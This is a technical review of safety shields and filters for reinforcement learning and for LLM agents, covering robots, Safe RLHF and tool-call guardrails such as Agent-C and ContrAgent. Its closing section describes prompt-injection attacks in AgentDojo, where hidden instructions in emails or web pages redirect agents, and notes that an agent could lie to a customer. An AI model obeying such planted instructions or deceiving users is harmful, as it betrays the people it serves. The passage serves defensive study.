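A deadlocked robot breaks no safety rule, so a designer might add a liveness rule requiring it to eventually reach its goal. A shield can block actions that make the goal unreachable, but this does not force the robot to make progress. If the parcel robot has no deadline, waiting one more step never makes delivery impossible, so the shield always allows it and the robot may wait forever.

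Liveness can also depend on the environment. GR(1) ("generalized reactivity of rank 1") specifications therefore pair assumptions about the environment with guarantees about the system. Both can include rules that always hold and conditions that must keep recurring, written GF in temporal logic. The system has to meet its guarantees only if the environment meets the assumptions. Computing a controller from a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, whereas for general LTL it can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

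*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, but it must be off after methane appears, because pumping could cause an explosion. The designer therefore assumes that high water and methane never occur together. High water must also always clear eventually, which is impossible if methane never goes away, so the specification assumes there will always be another time when methane is absent for two steps in a row. The shield keeps the system in states from which all the guarantees can be met, but the agent still has to meet them.

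If high water and methane do occur together, the pumping rules conflict and permit no action. Georgescu and colleagues' method then repairs the specification while the system runs. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the broken assumption so that it allows what happened. A second program checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If not, the first program weakens the guarantees too. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane.

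They trained agents where the original assumption held and tested them where it did not. Rewards closer to zero are better:

| Controller | Runs that met the repaired guarantees | Average reward | Actions the shield replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, no shield | 0% | −672 | none |
| Deep Q-learning, fixed shield that permits any action in a conflict | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Deep Q-learning, self-repairing shield | 100% | −765 | 19% |
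| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 | no shield |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1% | −691 | no shield |

The self-repairing shield reduced the agent's reward, but by much less than the fixed controller did. However, it met only the repaired guarantees, which are weaker than the originals. Under them, the pump stays off during high water for as long as methane is present.

In a version of Seaquest where oxygen ran out faster than assumed, the repair kept the rule that the submarine must not run out of oxygen but dropped some of the goals to reach divers. The submarine never ran out in the tests, and the agent scored about 59, compared with about 20 for CPO and Lagrangian PPO. An engineer still has to judge whether the remaining goals are good enough.

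### Tasks with deadlines

A deadline turns liveness into a safety requirement, as in the parcel rule. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses such requirements for real-valued quantities, such as distances, with explicit time windows. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce STL tasks throughout learning. One of their rules is

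G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger 1 ∨ charger 2)

It requires a robot to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps. For a single charger, the barrier is the time left minus the longest time the trip could take:

b = τ − (D + u_c τ)/(u − w)

Here τ is the time left, D is the distance to the charger, u and u_c are the top speeds of the robot and the charger, and w is the strongest disturbance. Suppose u, u_c and w are 1, 0.4 and 0.1 m/s, and the charger is 18 metres away. The barrier reaches zero when 36 seconds remain, so the robot has to leave by then. If the charger were guaranteed to stand still, the robot could keep working until 20 seconds remained. For several targets, the method plans an order of visits and enforces whichever barrier is lowest.

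During learning, the robot satisfied the charger rule 99.56% of the time. A harder task added two randomly moving targets. The robot had to reach each target within a time window and stay at it for ten steps. It satisfied this task 95.2% of the time. In both cases, it earned less reward than an unconstrained agent because it had to keep leaving the area where it earned reward.

Most failures were late arrivals. The filter's slack variable ε lets the robot miss a deadline when its speed limit leaves no alternative. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the delay is at most ε/α, but the filter chooses ε while it runs, so this bound is not known in advance. The method also assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction. A robot that has to turn first would need a more cautious estimate of travel time and would have to leave even earlier.

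## Evidence on high-dimensional systems

In the experiments so far, filters with complete safety proofs protected systems with at most ten state variables, or finite models with about 100,000 states. Many robots that engineers would like to train with RL have dozens of moving parts and take input from cameras.

### Measuring size and safety

The state dimension is the number of variables needed to predict what the system will do next. The observation dimension is the number of inputs the agent or filter receives, which can be far larger. A 128 × 128-pixel overhead image of a car has 16,384 inputs, but if nothing else moves, the car's position and heading determine every pixel. The number of constraints matters too, because constraints can conflict. It also matters whether a test ran in simulation or on hardware.

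The evidence for safety can be a proof, a statistical bound or only a count of observed failures. If n independent trials contain no failure, the failure rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This limit is 18% for 15 trials, 5.8% for 50 and 0.03% for 10,000.

### Proofs on small benchmarks

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of enforcing hard constraints during learning. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen by a backup policy or at random. Action projection swaps it for the nearest safe action, as a barrier filter does. Action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions, as a pre-shield does.

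The experiments used a pendulum with two state variables and a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, with six. Across five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each, the protected agents never violated the constraints, but unprotected agents still violated them after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average. Penalising the agent for each intervention raised the reward for both replacement and projection above the average for unprotected agents.

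All three methods used the same safe set, and the way they represented it limits the size of the systems they can handle. The algorithm that computes the set can handle larger systems, but checking an action requires a list of the set's flat faces. This list can grow very quickly for a zonotope, a common shape formed by summing line segments called generators. A zonotope with 20 generators in six dimensions can have about 31,000 faces, and one with 40 generators in twelve dimensions can have about 4.6 billion.

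Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to transfer to real systems because engineers often verify a simplified model with few variables and add a disturbance term to cover the difference. They can then test whether this model accounts for all recorded behaviour of the real system. This is reasonable for a drone if only its position matters for safety. But a learning agent may produce motions that were not recorded, and a disturbance term large enough to cover them may leave no useful safe set.

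### A simulator in place of equations

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs no equations of motion. It queries a function, such as a simulator, that returns the next state for any state and action, and uses the results to build a barrier function and safe actions. Zhao and colleagues prove that the system reaches the safe set in finite time and then stays there. On Safety Gym, their agents had no safety violations and earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of leading safe RL methods.

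The algorithm is described as model-free, but it uses a simulator in place of a model. Safety Gym is also a simulator, so these tests do not show what happens when the simulator the algorithm queries differs from the real system.

### A learned linear model for a humanoid

RAMPS, a shield by Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, learns its model from the agent's experience. The model is linear:

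s′ = As + Ba + c + w

where the matrices A and B and the offset c come from data, and no component of the error w may exceed ε. The state s can consist of the original variables or of features that a neural network computes from them. Because the model is linear, predictions several steps ahead are linear in the planned actions, and the shield can find the closest safe action with a quadratic program.

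Each constraint is a flat boundary p·s + b ≤ 0, with barrier h(s) = −(p·s + b). For a plan of up to five steps, the shield requires

h(predicted state after j steps) ≥ λʲh(s) + E_j

where λ is at most 1 and E_j is the largest error that can build up over j steps:

E_j = ε(‖p‖₁ + ‖pᵀA‖₁ + … + ‖pᵀA^(j−1)‖₁)

The shield looks several steps ahead so that it can handle constraints that an action affects only after a delay. It uses the longest feasible plan, or a backup policy if no plan is feasible. Without the margin E_j, violations continued throughout training.

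Ambadkar and colleagues counted violations during training on five simulated tasks. The table gives the range of averages for three versions of RAMPS and three methods that constrain expected or total cost.

| Task | RAMPS | Cost-constrained methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 25–69 | 91–184 |
| Hopper | 49–193 | 620–703 |
| Cheetah | 7–26 | 122–185 |
| Ant | 111–242 | 1,221–1,883 |
| Humanoid | 11–154 | 172–319 |

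Another test limited 21 velocities of the humanoid at once. RAMPS had 256 violations, while the cost-constrained methods had more than 3,000 and earned about a tenth of the reward.

The humanoid has the largest state in any of these studies, with 348 numbers, but that count makes the problem look harder than it is. In the standard Gymnasium version, only 45 of them are positions and velocities. Most of the rest are derived quantities, such as the inertias of body parts and the forces on them.

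The safety theorem requires the quadratic program to have a solution at every step and the model error to stay below ε. On the humanoid, the program always had a solution, so the violations must have another cause, such as larger model errors or data collection before the first model existed. Ambadkar and colleagues set ε at the 99th percentile of the errors on held-out data, so they expect about 1% of errors to exceed it. Their bound on the probability of staying safe for K steps is 1 − Kδ. With this ε, δ is slightly more than 0.01, so the bound guarantees nothing beyond 99 steps.

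A stricter ε would need far more data. Guaranteeing 95% safety over 1,000 steps would require a δ of 0.00005, which, by the formula for δ, would take about 4 trillion held-out samples. The theorem also assumes that the errors are independent draws from one distribution, but a learning agent keeps changing which states it visits.

### Reachability in 80 dimensions

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin et al., September 2026) presents a neural solver that avoids the value gradients DeepReach needs. In control-affine systems, the safest action usually lies at the limits of the controls, as full braking does. The solver therefore tries each control at its lower and upper limits, predicts the next state for both, and compares their learned safety values. A policy network learns to imitate the better choice. Training works backwards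 from the end of the horizon in short windows, and the solver freezes each window's networks before training those for the preceding window.

The largest benchmark is a network of 80 variables, of which the controller can influence 79. It splits into small problems that can be solved exactly, so Feng and colleagues could measure the solver's errors. The solver labelled 2.1% of the failing states as safe. An earlier neural solver did about equally well, and an RL baseline mislabelled 26%. Neural networks can evidently approximate a safety value in 80 dimensions, at least when the problem has such a simple structure, but with a 2.1% error rate, their labels don't prove that a state is safe.

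Statistical bounds were computed for two smaller problems without a known solution. In one, a quadrotor with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate within strict speed limits. The solver classified 3.73% of the state space as safe, and a subset covering 3.65% passed a test that limits its failure rate to 1%, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. The safe region is small partly because gravity makes most random starting states break the vertical speed limit. In the other problem, two cars with ten state variables between them met at a bottleneck, and 3.76% of the state space passed the same test. Neither comparison method produced a safe set that passed on either problem.

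They also trained a filter for a one-tenth-scale race car. Its inputs are a 128 × 128 image of the track, four measurements of the car's motion and a setting for the assumed disturbance, or 16,389 numbers in total. The car's own state has only about seven variables: those four measurements, two coordinates and a heading. In 50 simulated trials of 40 seconds, the filtered car never crashed, while the unfiltered controller crashed in about half.

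A physical car with the filter then completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision. Without the filter, it had three collisions in its first lap. Ten laps without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 26% per lap. The car also had help with perception. A laptop drew the track image from a map recorded on a slow first lap, and motion-capture cameras supplied the car's position.

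### Filters that work on camera images

Some failures are easy to see but hard to define in terms of state variables, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, handle them with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state for each action. A classifier trained on labelled images gives a margin h(z), which is negative for failures. RL then learns a safety value from imagined trajectories, using a discounted form of

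V(z) = min{ h(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

This is the reachability recursion with an average over the model's predictions.

Even an exact solution would guarantee safety only in the world model's predictions. If the encoder represents two physical situations identically, the filter cannot treat them differently, and if the model mispredicts an action's outcome, the filter may allow a real failure. Averaging over outcomes is also weaker than planning for the worst case. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a state with value 1 and a 10% chance of leading to one with value −2, from which failure is certain. The average is 0.7, so the filter allows the action. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the model, the classifier and the safety value may all contain errors.

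The first test of the method used a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives the exact answer. Working from images, the filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where an exact controller would always succeed. A policy trained on the true state avoided it from 246, so using images reduced performance only slightly in this test.

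The method was less reliable at manipulation. A simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 attempts, and all other attempts succeeded. On a real arm lifting an open bag of sweets, it reduced spills from 11 of 15 attempts to 4, three of which involved a single sweet. It also worked for bags of the same sweets in new colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two bags of another brand, which were stiffer and moved in ways the world model had never learned.

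The choice of vision model for encoding images also matters. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang et al., 2025) compared five existing models in four simulated environments. Fine-tuning the vision model together with the filter substantially improved collision avoidance. However, this changes the latent states, so a world model trained on the old ones no longer works with the filter.

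Later filters cover several robots or several constraints. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter for different two-armed robots and tested it on five simulated tasks with a box in the way. The unfiltered controller hit the box in 64.1% of episodes. The filter reduced this to 39.8% on robots used in training and 49.8% on new robots, though collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0% on one of the new robots. The filter's discount factor may partly explain why collisions remained common. At 0.9 per step and 25 steps per second, safety margins more than a second ahead make up only about 7% of the total weight.

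*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that lets the user state the constraint in words. The filter reduced violations in simulated manipulation tasks but only partly transferred to constraints not in its training data.

### Thousands of trials on a robot hand

In the largest hardware test, from October 2026, Chuang, Shah and colleagues trained a robot hand with 16 joints to move an object to a given position and orientation without dropping it (*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*). The system has about 44 state variables, made up of an angle and a speed for each joint and 12 numbers for the object's pose and motion. The experiments covered four objects, six wrist orientations and 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours.

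Their filter adds a correction δ to every action instead of checking whether the action is safe. During training, it earns

1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16)

at each step until the object falls, so it learns to prevent drops with small corrections. A lower weight w allows larger corrections.

| Source of the object's position | Filter | Drops in 1,200 goals | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Off | 16 | 95.2% |
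| Motion capture | On | 4 | 91.5% |
| Depth camera | Off | 88 | 71.8% |
| Depth camera | On | 46 | 66.7% |

With the depth camera, 40 of the remaining 46 drops involved a wineglass, whose position the camera policy often misjudged.

In simulation with a rubber duck, this filter reduced drops from 9.1% to 4.5% of goals and barely changed the share of goals reached. A filter based on a learned reachability value had a similar drop rate, but its share of goals reached was 9 percentage points lower. Chuang and colleagues suggest that slips are hard to predict because a barely visible finger movement can cause one. A reachability filter has to detect the danger before it acts, whereas theirs constantly makes small corrections.

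The filter did not help in every new situation. When the hand had to pick up the duck from a table and set it upright, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts without the filter and 3 of 10 with it.

### Do proof and scale occur together?

The table lists the largest or most demanding system from each study, and three from Feng and colleagues. It also includes the PS2-RL quadrotor, whose filter simulates a learned backup policy.

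| System | State variables | Observation | Constraints | Setting | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues | 6 | State | Limits on the state | Simulation | Proved for a model with bounded disturbances |
| PS2-RL quadrotor | 10 | State | 1 ceiling, later 2 walls | Simulation | Proved for exactly known dynamics |
| Safety Gym robots, Zhao and colleagues | Varies by robot | Varies by robot | Varies by task | Simulation | Proved for the queried simulator |
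| Humanoid, Ambadkar and colleagues | 348, including derived quantities | State | 21 velocity limits | Simulation | Conditional theorem; 256 violations observed |
| Quadrotor at a gate, Feng and colleagues | 13 | State | Gate and speed limits | Simulation | Failure rate of at most 1% in the verified set |
| Network, Feng and colleagues | 80 | State | 1 | Simulation | 2.1% of failing states labelled safe |
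| Race car, Feng and colleagues | About 7 | 16,389 numbers | Track edges | Both | No collisions in 50 trials and 10 real laps |
| Arm with a bag, Nakamura and colleagues | No agreed description | 2 colour images, 256 × 256 | 1 | Hardware | 4 spills in 15 attempts |
| Humanoid with a bowl, Tabbara and colleagues | At least 50 | Camera image and joint readings | 1 | Simulation | Observed, 50 episodes per condition |
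| Two-armed robots (CrossSafe), Tabbara and colleagues | At least 24 | Several camera images | 1 box | Simulation | Collisions in 40–50% of episodes |
| Arm with worded constraints, Tabbara and colleagues | Arm and objects | Camera images and text | Several | Simulation | Fewer violations observed |
| Robot hand, Chuang and colleagues | About 44 | Object pose or 19,200-pixel depth image | 1 | Hardware | 4 or 46 drops in 1,200 goals |

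The work reviewed here rarely proves safety for high-dimensional systems. The largest system with a complete proof and a known number of state variables is the PS2-RL quadrotor, which has ten. Zhao and colleagues' theorem could cover larger robots, but its guarantee holds only to the extent that the simulator is correct. For finite shields, just five variables with ten levels each would produce 100,000 states.

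Computing time does not necessarily limit PS2-RL to systems with ten state variables. It grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables, so a 40-variable robot would need about 64 times as much computing time as the 10-variable quadrotor. Finding a model accurate enough for the proof to apply may be the harder problem.

The benchmarks also make some results look more general than they are. The 80-variable network splits into small problems, the humanoid's velocity limits are flat boundaries that suit a linear shield, and CrossSafe's obstacle never moves.

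Trials are often not independent either. The hand attempted its goals in runs of 50, with one policy per object. The 10,000 safe episodes in PS2-RL's test with added walls came from ten trained policies. Even if trials were independent, engineers would need about 3 million without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. If each trial took ten seconds, the time the hand had for each goal, this would take almost a year of continuous testing, and they would have to start again whenever they retrained the policy or the filter.

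## Constraints and shields for language-model agents

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes this process as an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. The designer knows the dynamics exactly, but nobody has an equation for the cost, because the harm in a text depends on its meaning. The state space is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens.

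Many training methods score only the finished response, which reduces the problem to a single decision. An LLM becomes an agent when it can call tools, such as a customer database or a payment service. The dynamics then include what happens outside the model, such as a tool's effects and the user's next message.

| | Token by token | Whole response | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Text so far | Prompt | Past calls and results, and the data behind the tools |
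| Action | Next token | Response | Tool call |
| Dynamics | Append the token | None, as the episode ends | The tool runs and returns a result, and the user may reply |
| Cost or constraint | Harm score after the last token | Harm score | A broken rule, or a margin to failure |

### A budget on a learned harm score

Developers commonly train LLMs with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response in each pair higher. The LLM then learns by RL to write responses that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

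Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harm. They trained a reward model r for the first and a cost model c for the second, and then solved a CMDP with the Lagrangian method:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × (KL divergence from the original model) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a prompt and y is the response. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the cost model's training loss. One part of the loss compares two responses and pushes the more harmful one's score above the other's. Another part uses safety labels to push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Zero then separates safe responses from unsafe ones, so it is a natural budget.

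Safe responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. Suppose 90% of a model's responses have a cost of −2 and the other 10% have a cost of +10. The average cost is −0.8, so the model meets a budget of zero even though 10% of its responses are harmful. If costs were never negative, a very small budget would limit the probability of a violation, but it doesn't guarantee this here.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF lowered the cost scores of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to prompts designed to provoke harm. A cost model assigned these scores, so any errors it makes also affect the reported result.

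### A held-out safety test

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the trained model really meets the budget. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their algorithm sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a pessimistic constraint:

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

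The budget is τ, and K depends on the sample sizes and on δ, the permitted probability of error. The pessimism makes the model more likely to pass the test that follows. The algorithm generates responses to the m prompts it set aside and calculates an upper confidence limit

U = mean cost + t × s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of these costs and t comes from Student's t distribution. If U is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

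The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the algorithm does not return a model whose expected cost exceeds τ. Expected cost is the average score that a learned cost model assigns to responses, over prompts from one fixed distribution. The theorem does not limit how many responses are harmful, or how harmful people would find them. In the example, the model's costs have a standard deviation of 3.6, so with 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, U is about −0.73 and the model passes easily.

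The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but attackers do not. If all the harmful responses in the example come from one kind of prompt, a user who sends only that kind gets a harmful response every time.

The budget is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues left out the part of the loss that ties zero to the safety labels. The remaining terms depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the loss. The theorem still holds, but a cost of zero has no fixed meaning.

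In 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the budget. If the runs were independent, that is just enough to put the failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence. In single runs with a larger model and budgets from 0 down to −12, the high-confidence version met all five budgets, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 rated the high-confidence version's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

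*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. At every cost level, the trained model should exceed that level no more often than a reference model does. For example, if the reference model exceeded a cost of +10 in 2% of its responses, a trained model that did so more often would violate the constraint. Because the standard is relative, a harmful reference model makes the constraint weak.

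### Fixed penalties and frozen models

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the budget:

maximise E[r] − λ max(0, E[c] − d)

In the earlier CMDP example, where the best policy was fast 25% of the time, this objective is highest at exactly that mix for any fixed λ above 6. This removes the tie between fast and slow that caused the oscillation.

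Pandit and colleagues prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward, the best policy for this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε. The penalty for a larger violation would exceed any reward gained from it. This threshold is sufficient for rewards between 0 and R_max, but if rewards can fall to −R_max, as the theorem's assumptions allow, λ has to be twice as large. The theorem applies to the exact optimum, which training may not reach. In practice, they use a moderate λ without knowing R_max. Despite its name, the method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", as they state.

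Pandit and colleagues' second change is to train the cost model as a classifier on safety labels alone. Safe RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons between responses. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can dominate and push a safe response's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe, merely because another response was safer. The Safe RLHF cost model rated as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. The classifier agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time, but a model in training may still learn to exploit its errors.

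Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the LLM's weights unchanged. Their method, LARA, works best when it samples several responses to a prompt and picks the one with the highest r − λc. To choose λ, it considers an ideal policy that makes each response more or less likely by a factor proportional to

exp((r − λc)/β)

Raising λ never raises this policy's expected cost, so a simple search on sample prompts finds the smallest λ that meets the budget. Picking the best of a few samples only approximates the ideal policy, but the calibrated λ met the budget in tests with two 3-billion-parameter models. LARA can also steer individual tokens, though only as a heuristic.

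Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harm. Changing λ made little difference when GPT-4o-mini judged the responses that LARA picked. The LARA paper attributes this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness largely rose and fell together. That may be right, but the main evidence that λ reduces harm then comes from learned cost models.

### Checking each tool call

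A good average is little comfort to a customer whose refund went to a thief. Tool calls permit stricter limits than free text because a program can read them exactly. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use this in a system called Agent-C, which enforces rules such as "authenticate before reading data". For a shop's support agent, the rule becomes a formula in first-order logic that amounts to:

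for every call that reads an order, some earlier call identified a user, and the order belongs to that user

Agent-C then handles each tool call as follows:

1. The LLM proposes a call.
2. Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as the order's owner, using queries that the tool's developers supply.
3. It adds the call to the record of past calls. A solver called Z3 checks whether some continuation of this record would satisfy all the rules.
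4. If the solver finds one, the call runs. If not, or if the solver runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call and the LLM generates another. After a set number of attempts, the LLM receives an error message instead.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can discard only the rejected call and resume generation from that point. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C must resend the whole prompt to their models.

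Kamath and colleagues prove that after every call Agent-C allows, the rules can still be satisfied. A shield gives a stronger guarantee because it accounts for what the environment might do, whereas Z3 only checks that some continuation satisfies the rules, even if that continuation depends on events the agent does not control. Suppose one rule requires an agent that opens an account to close it later, and another requires a supervisor's approval before closing. Agent-C allows the opening because approval might come, but if the supervisor refuses, the agent cannot meet its obligation. The theorem on complete runs therefore covers only runs that end with every obligation met.

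Rules that only specify what must come before a call avoid this problem. Unlike the braking car, the agent can always comply by making no more calls, so every state that breaks no rule is also safe. This is why Agent-C needs no model of its customers or databases.

### Retail and airline tests

The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. Conformance, the share of runs that broke no rule, rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. Utility, the share of tasks completed within the rules, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5.

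The conformance figures combine ordinary tasks with tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. Without Agent-C, they broke down as follows:

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 115 retail, ordinary | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| 50 airline, ordinary | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| 17 retail, adversarial | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| 17 airline, adversarial | 47.1% | 78.4% |

Like PS2-RL's perfect safety record, 100% conformance mainly confirms that the software works, since conformance is scored against the same policies that the filter enforces. Over the 165 ordinary tasks, utility rose by about 3 percentage points with both models. Apparently, retrying after a blocked call can let an agent complete a task in which it would otherwise have broken a rule.

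Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, an earlier system by Wang, Poskitt and Sun. An AgentSpec rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as blocking the call. With the open model Qwen3-32B, conformance on ordinary retail tasks was 37.7% without a guardrail, 84.1% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Utility on these tasks was also higher with Agent-C (53.3% against 37.4%), but on the airline tasks it was slightly higher with AgentSpec (38.7% against 35.8%).

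### Contracts between agent and environment

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) replaces the solver with automata like those used in shields. Its system, ContrAgent, writes each requirement as a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment (for example, that a policy service supplies valid authorisations) with a guarantee about the agent (for example, that it issues refunds only after approval). As in the GR(1) specification for the mine pump, the agent must meet the guarantee only if the assumption holds, so the operator can tell an agent's error from a fault in its environment.

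ContrAgent updates its contracts step by step, so a check takes about 0.1 milliseconds however long the run has lasted. But it checks each contract separately. Suppose one contract requires the agent to pay an invoice eventually, and another forbids payments after the account is locked. If the agent proposes to lock the account before paying, ContrAgent allows it because each contract can still be satisfied on its own. Once the account is locked, the agent cannot satisfy both. Agent-C's joint check would reject the lock. ContrAgent also checks for conflicts between contracts in advance, but this pair passes because paying before locking satisfies both.

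Xiao and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on customer-service procedures in seven domains:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, the contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs recorded from a range of models. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements the contracts did not cover. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

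### Steering to a safe alternative

Blocking a tool call works for an agent that processes refunds, but an agent that refuses to steer a moving car may cause a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore train a guardrail that replaces dangerous actions. The guardrail learns a discounted safety value, as in reachability analysis, but from a text description of the situation instead of state variables. The designer defines failure as an outcome in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget.

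One of their tasks is to bring a shopping cart under $50 before checkout, with a limited number of removals. Suppose the cart holds items at $45, $25 and $20, and the agent can remove only one. Removing the $20 item lowers the total to $70 but makes overspending inevitable, while removing the $45 item leaves $45. A guardrail that checks only one step ahead would allow the agent to remove the $20 item.

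In a simulated driving task, the guardrail, a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it drove by itself. The rate was 85.2% for a filter with access to the car's true state and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The guardrail's predictions overstated its ability to recover, and it flagged only 56% of the actions that led to failure.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor that stops the run when it expects the next action to cause a crash. Runs with the monitor had the fewest crashes, because stopping a simulation is always safe, but the car reached the goal no more often than without the monitor. Adding a recovery policy helped little, because the monitor detected danger too late.

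In the shopping task, the guardrail and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget, while the model before fine-tuning kept five. In another driving test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated human driver, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The prompt already gave the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, so this test measured persuasion more than judgment. The method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and the learned value has no formal proof.

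### What the rules leave out

Agent-C's theorem covers the formal rules, which may differ from the policy in English. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' formal version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Agent-C would therefore allow a refund to a stranger's gift card unless the refund tool or another rule checks who owns it.

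LLMs can write the rules too. Rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the retail policy led to the same conformance and utility as the handwritten ones. That test used ordinary tasks, which are unlikely to expose a gap that an attacker would look for. An LLM also writes ContrAgent's rules, and people review them before use.

Rules can also be too literal. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 and found that in 97–99% of the successful runs, the model broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Strictly enforcing that rule would have interrupted nearly all of these runs over a matter of formatting.

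Both systems also depend on receiving accurate information. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, so if a colleague reassigns an order between the check and the call, the call still goes ahead using outdated data. Where a policy requires the customer's consent, the agent records it by calling a tool named action_confirmed. The rule can check that the agent made this call, but not that the customer agreed. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately. It can withhold a tool's result from the agent, but it cannot undo the tool's actions.

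Some harms involve no forbidden tool call. In the AgentDojo benchmark, attackers hide instructions in emails and web pages that the agent reads. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 models and found that contracts would have reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. The contracts took each task's legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference data, which a real deployment would lack. Of the attacks the contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent, and others achieved the attacker's goal through the agent's written reply. An agent can likewise read an order with full authorisation and then lie to the customer about the order's contents.

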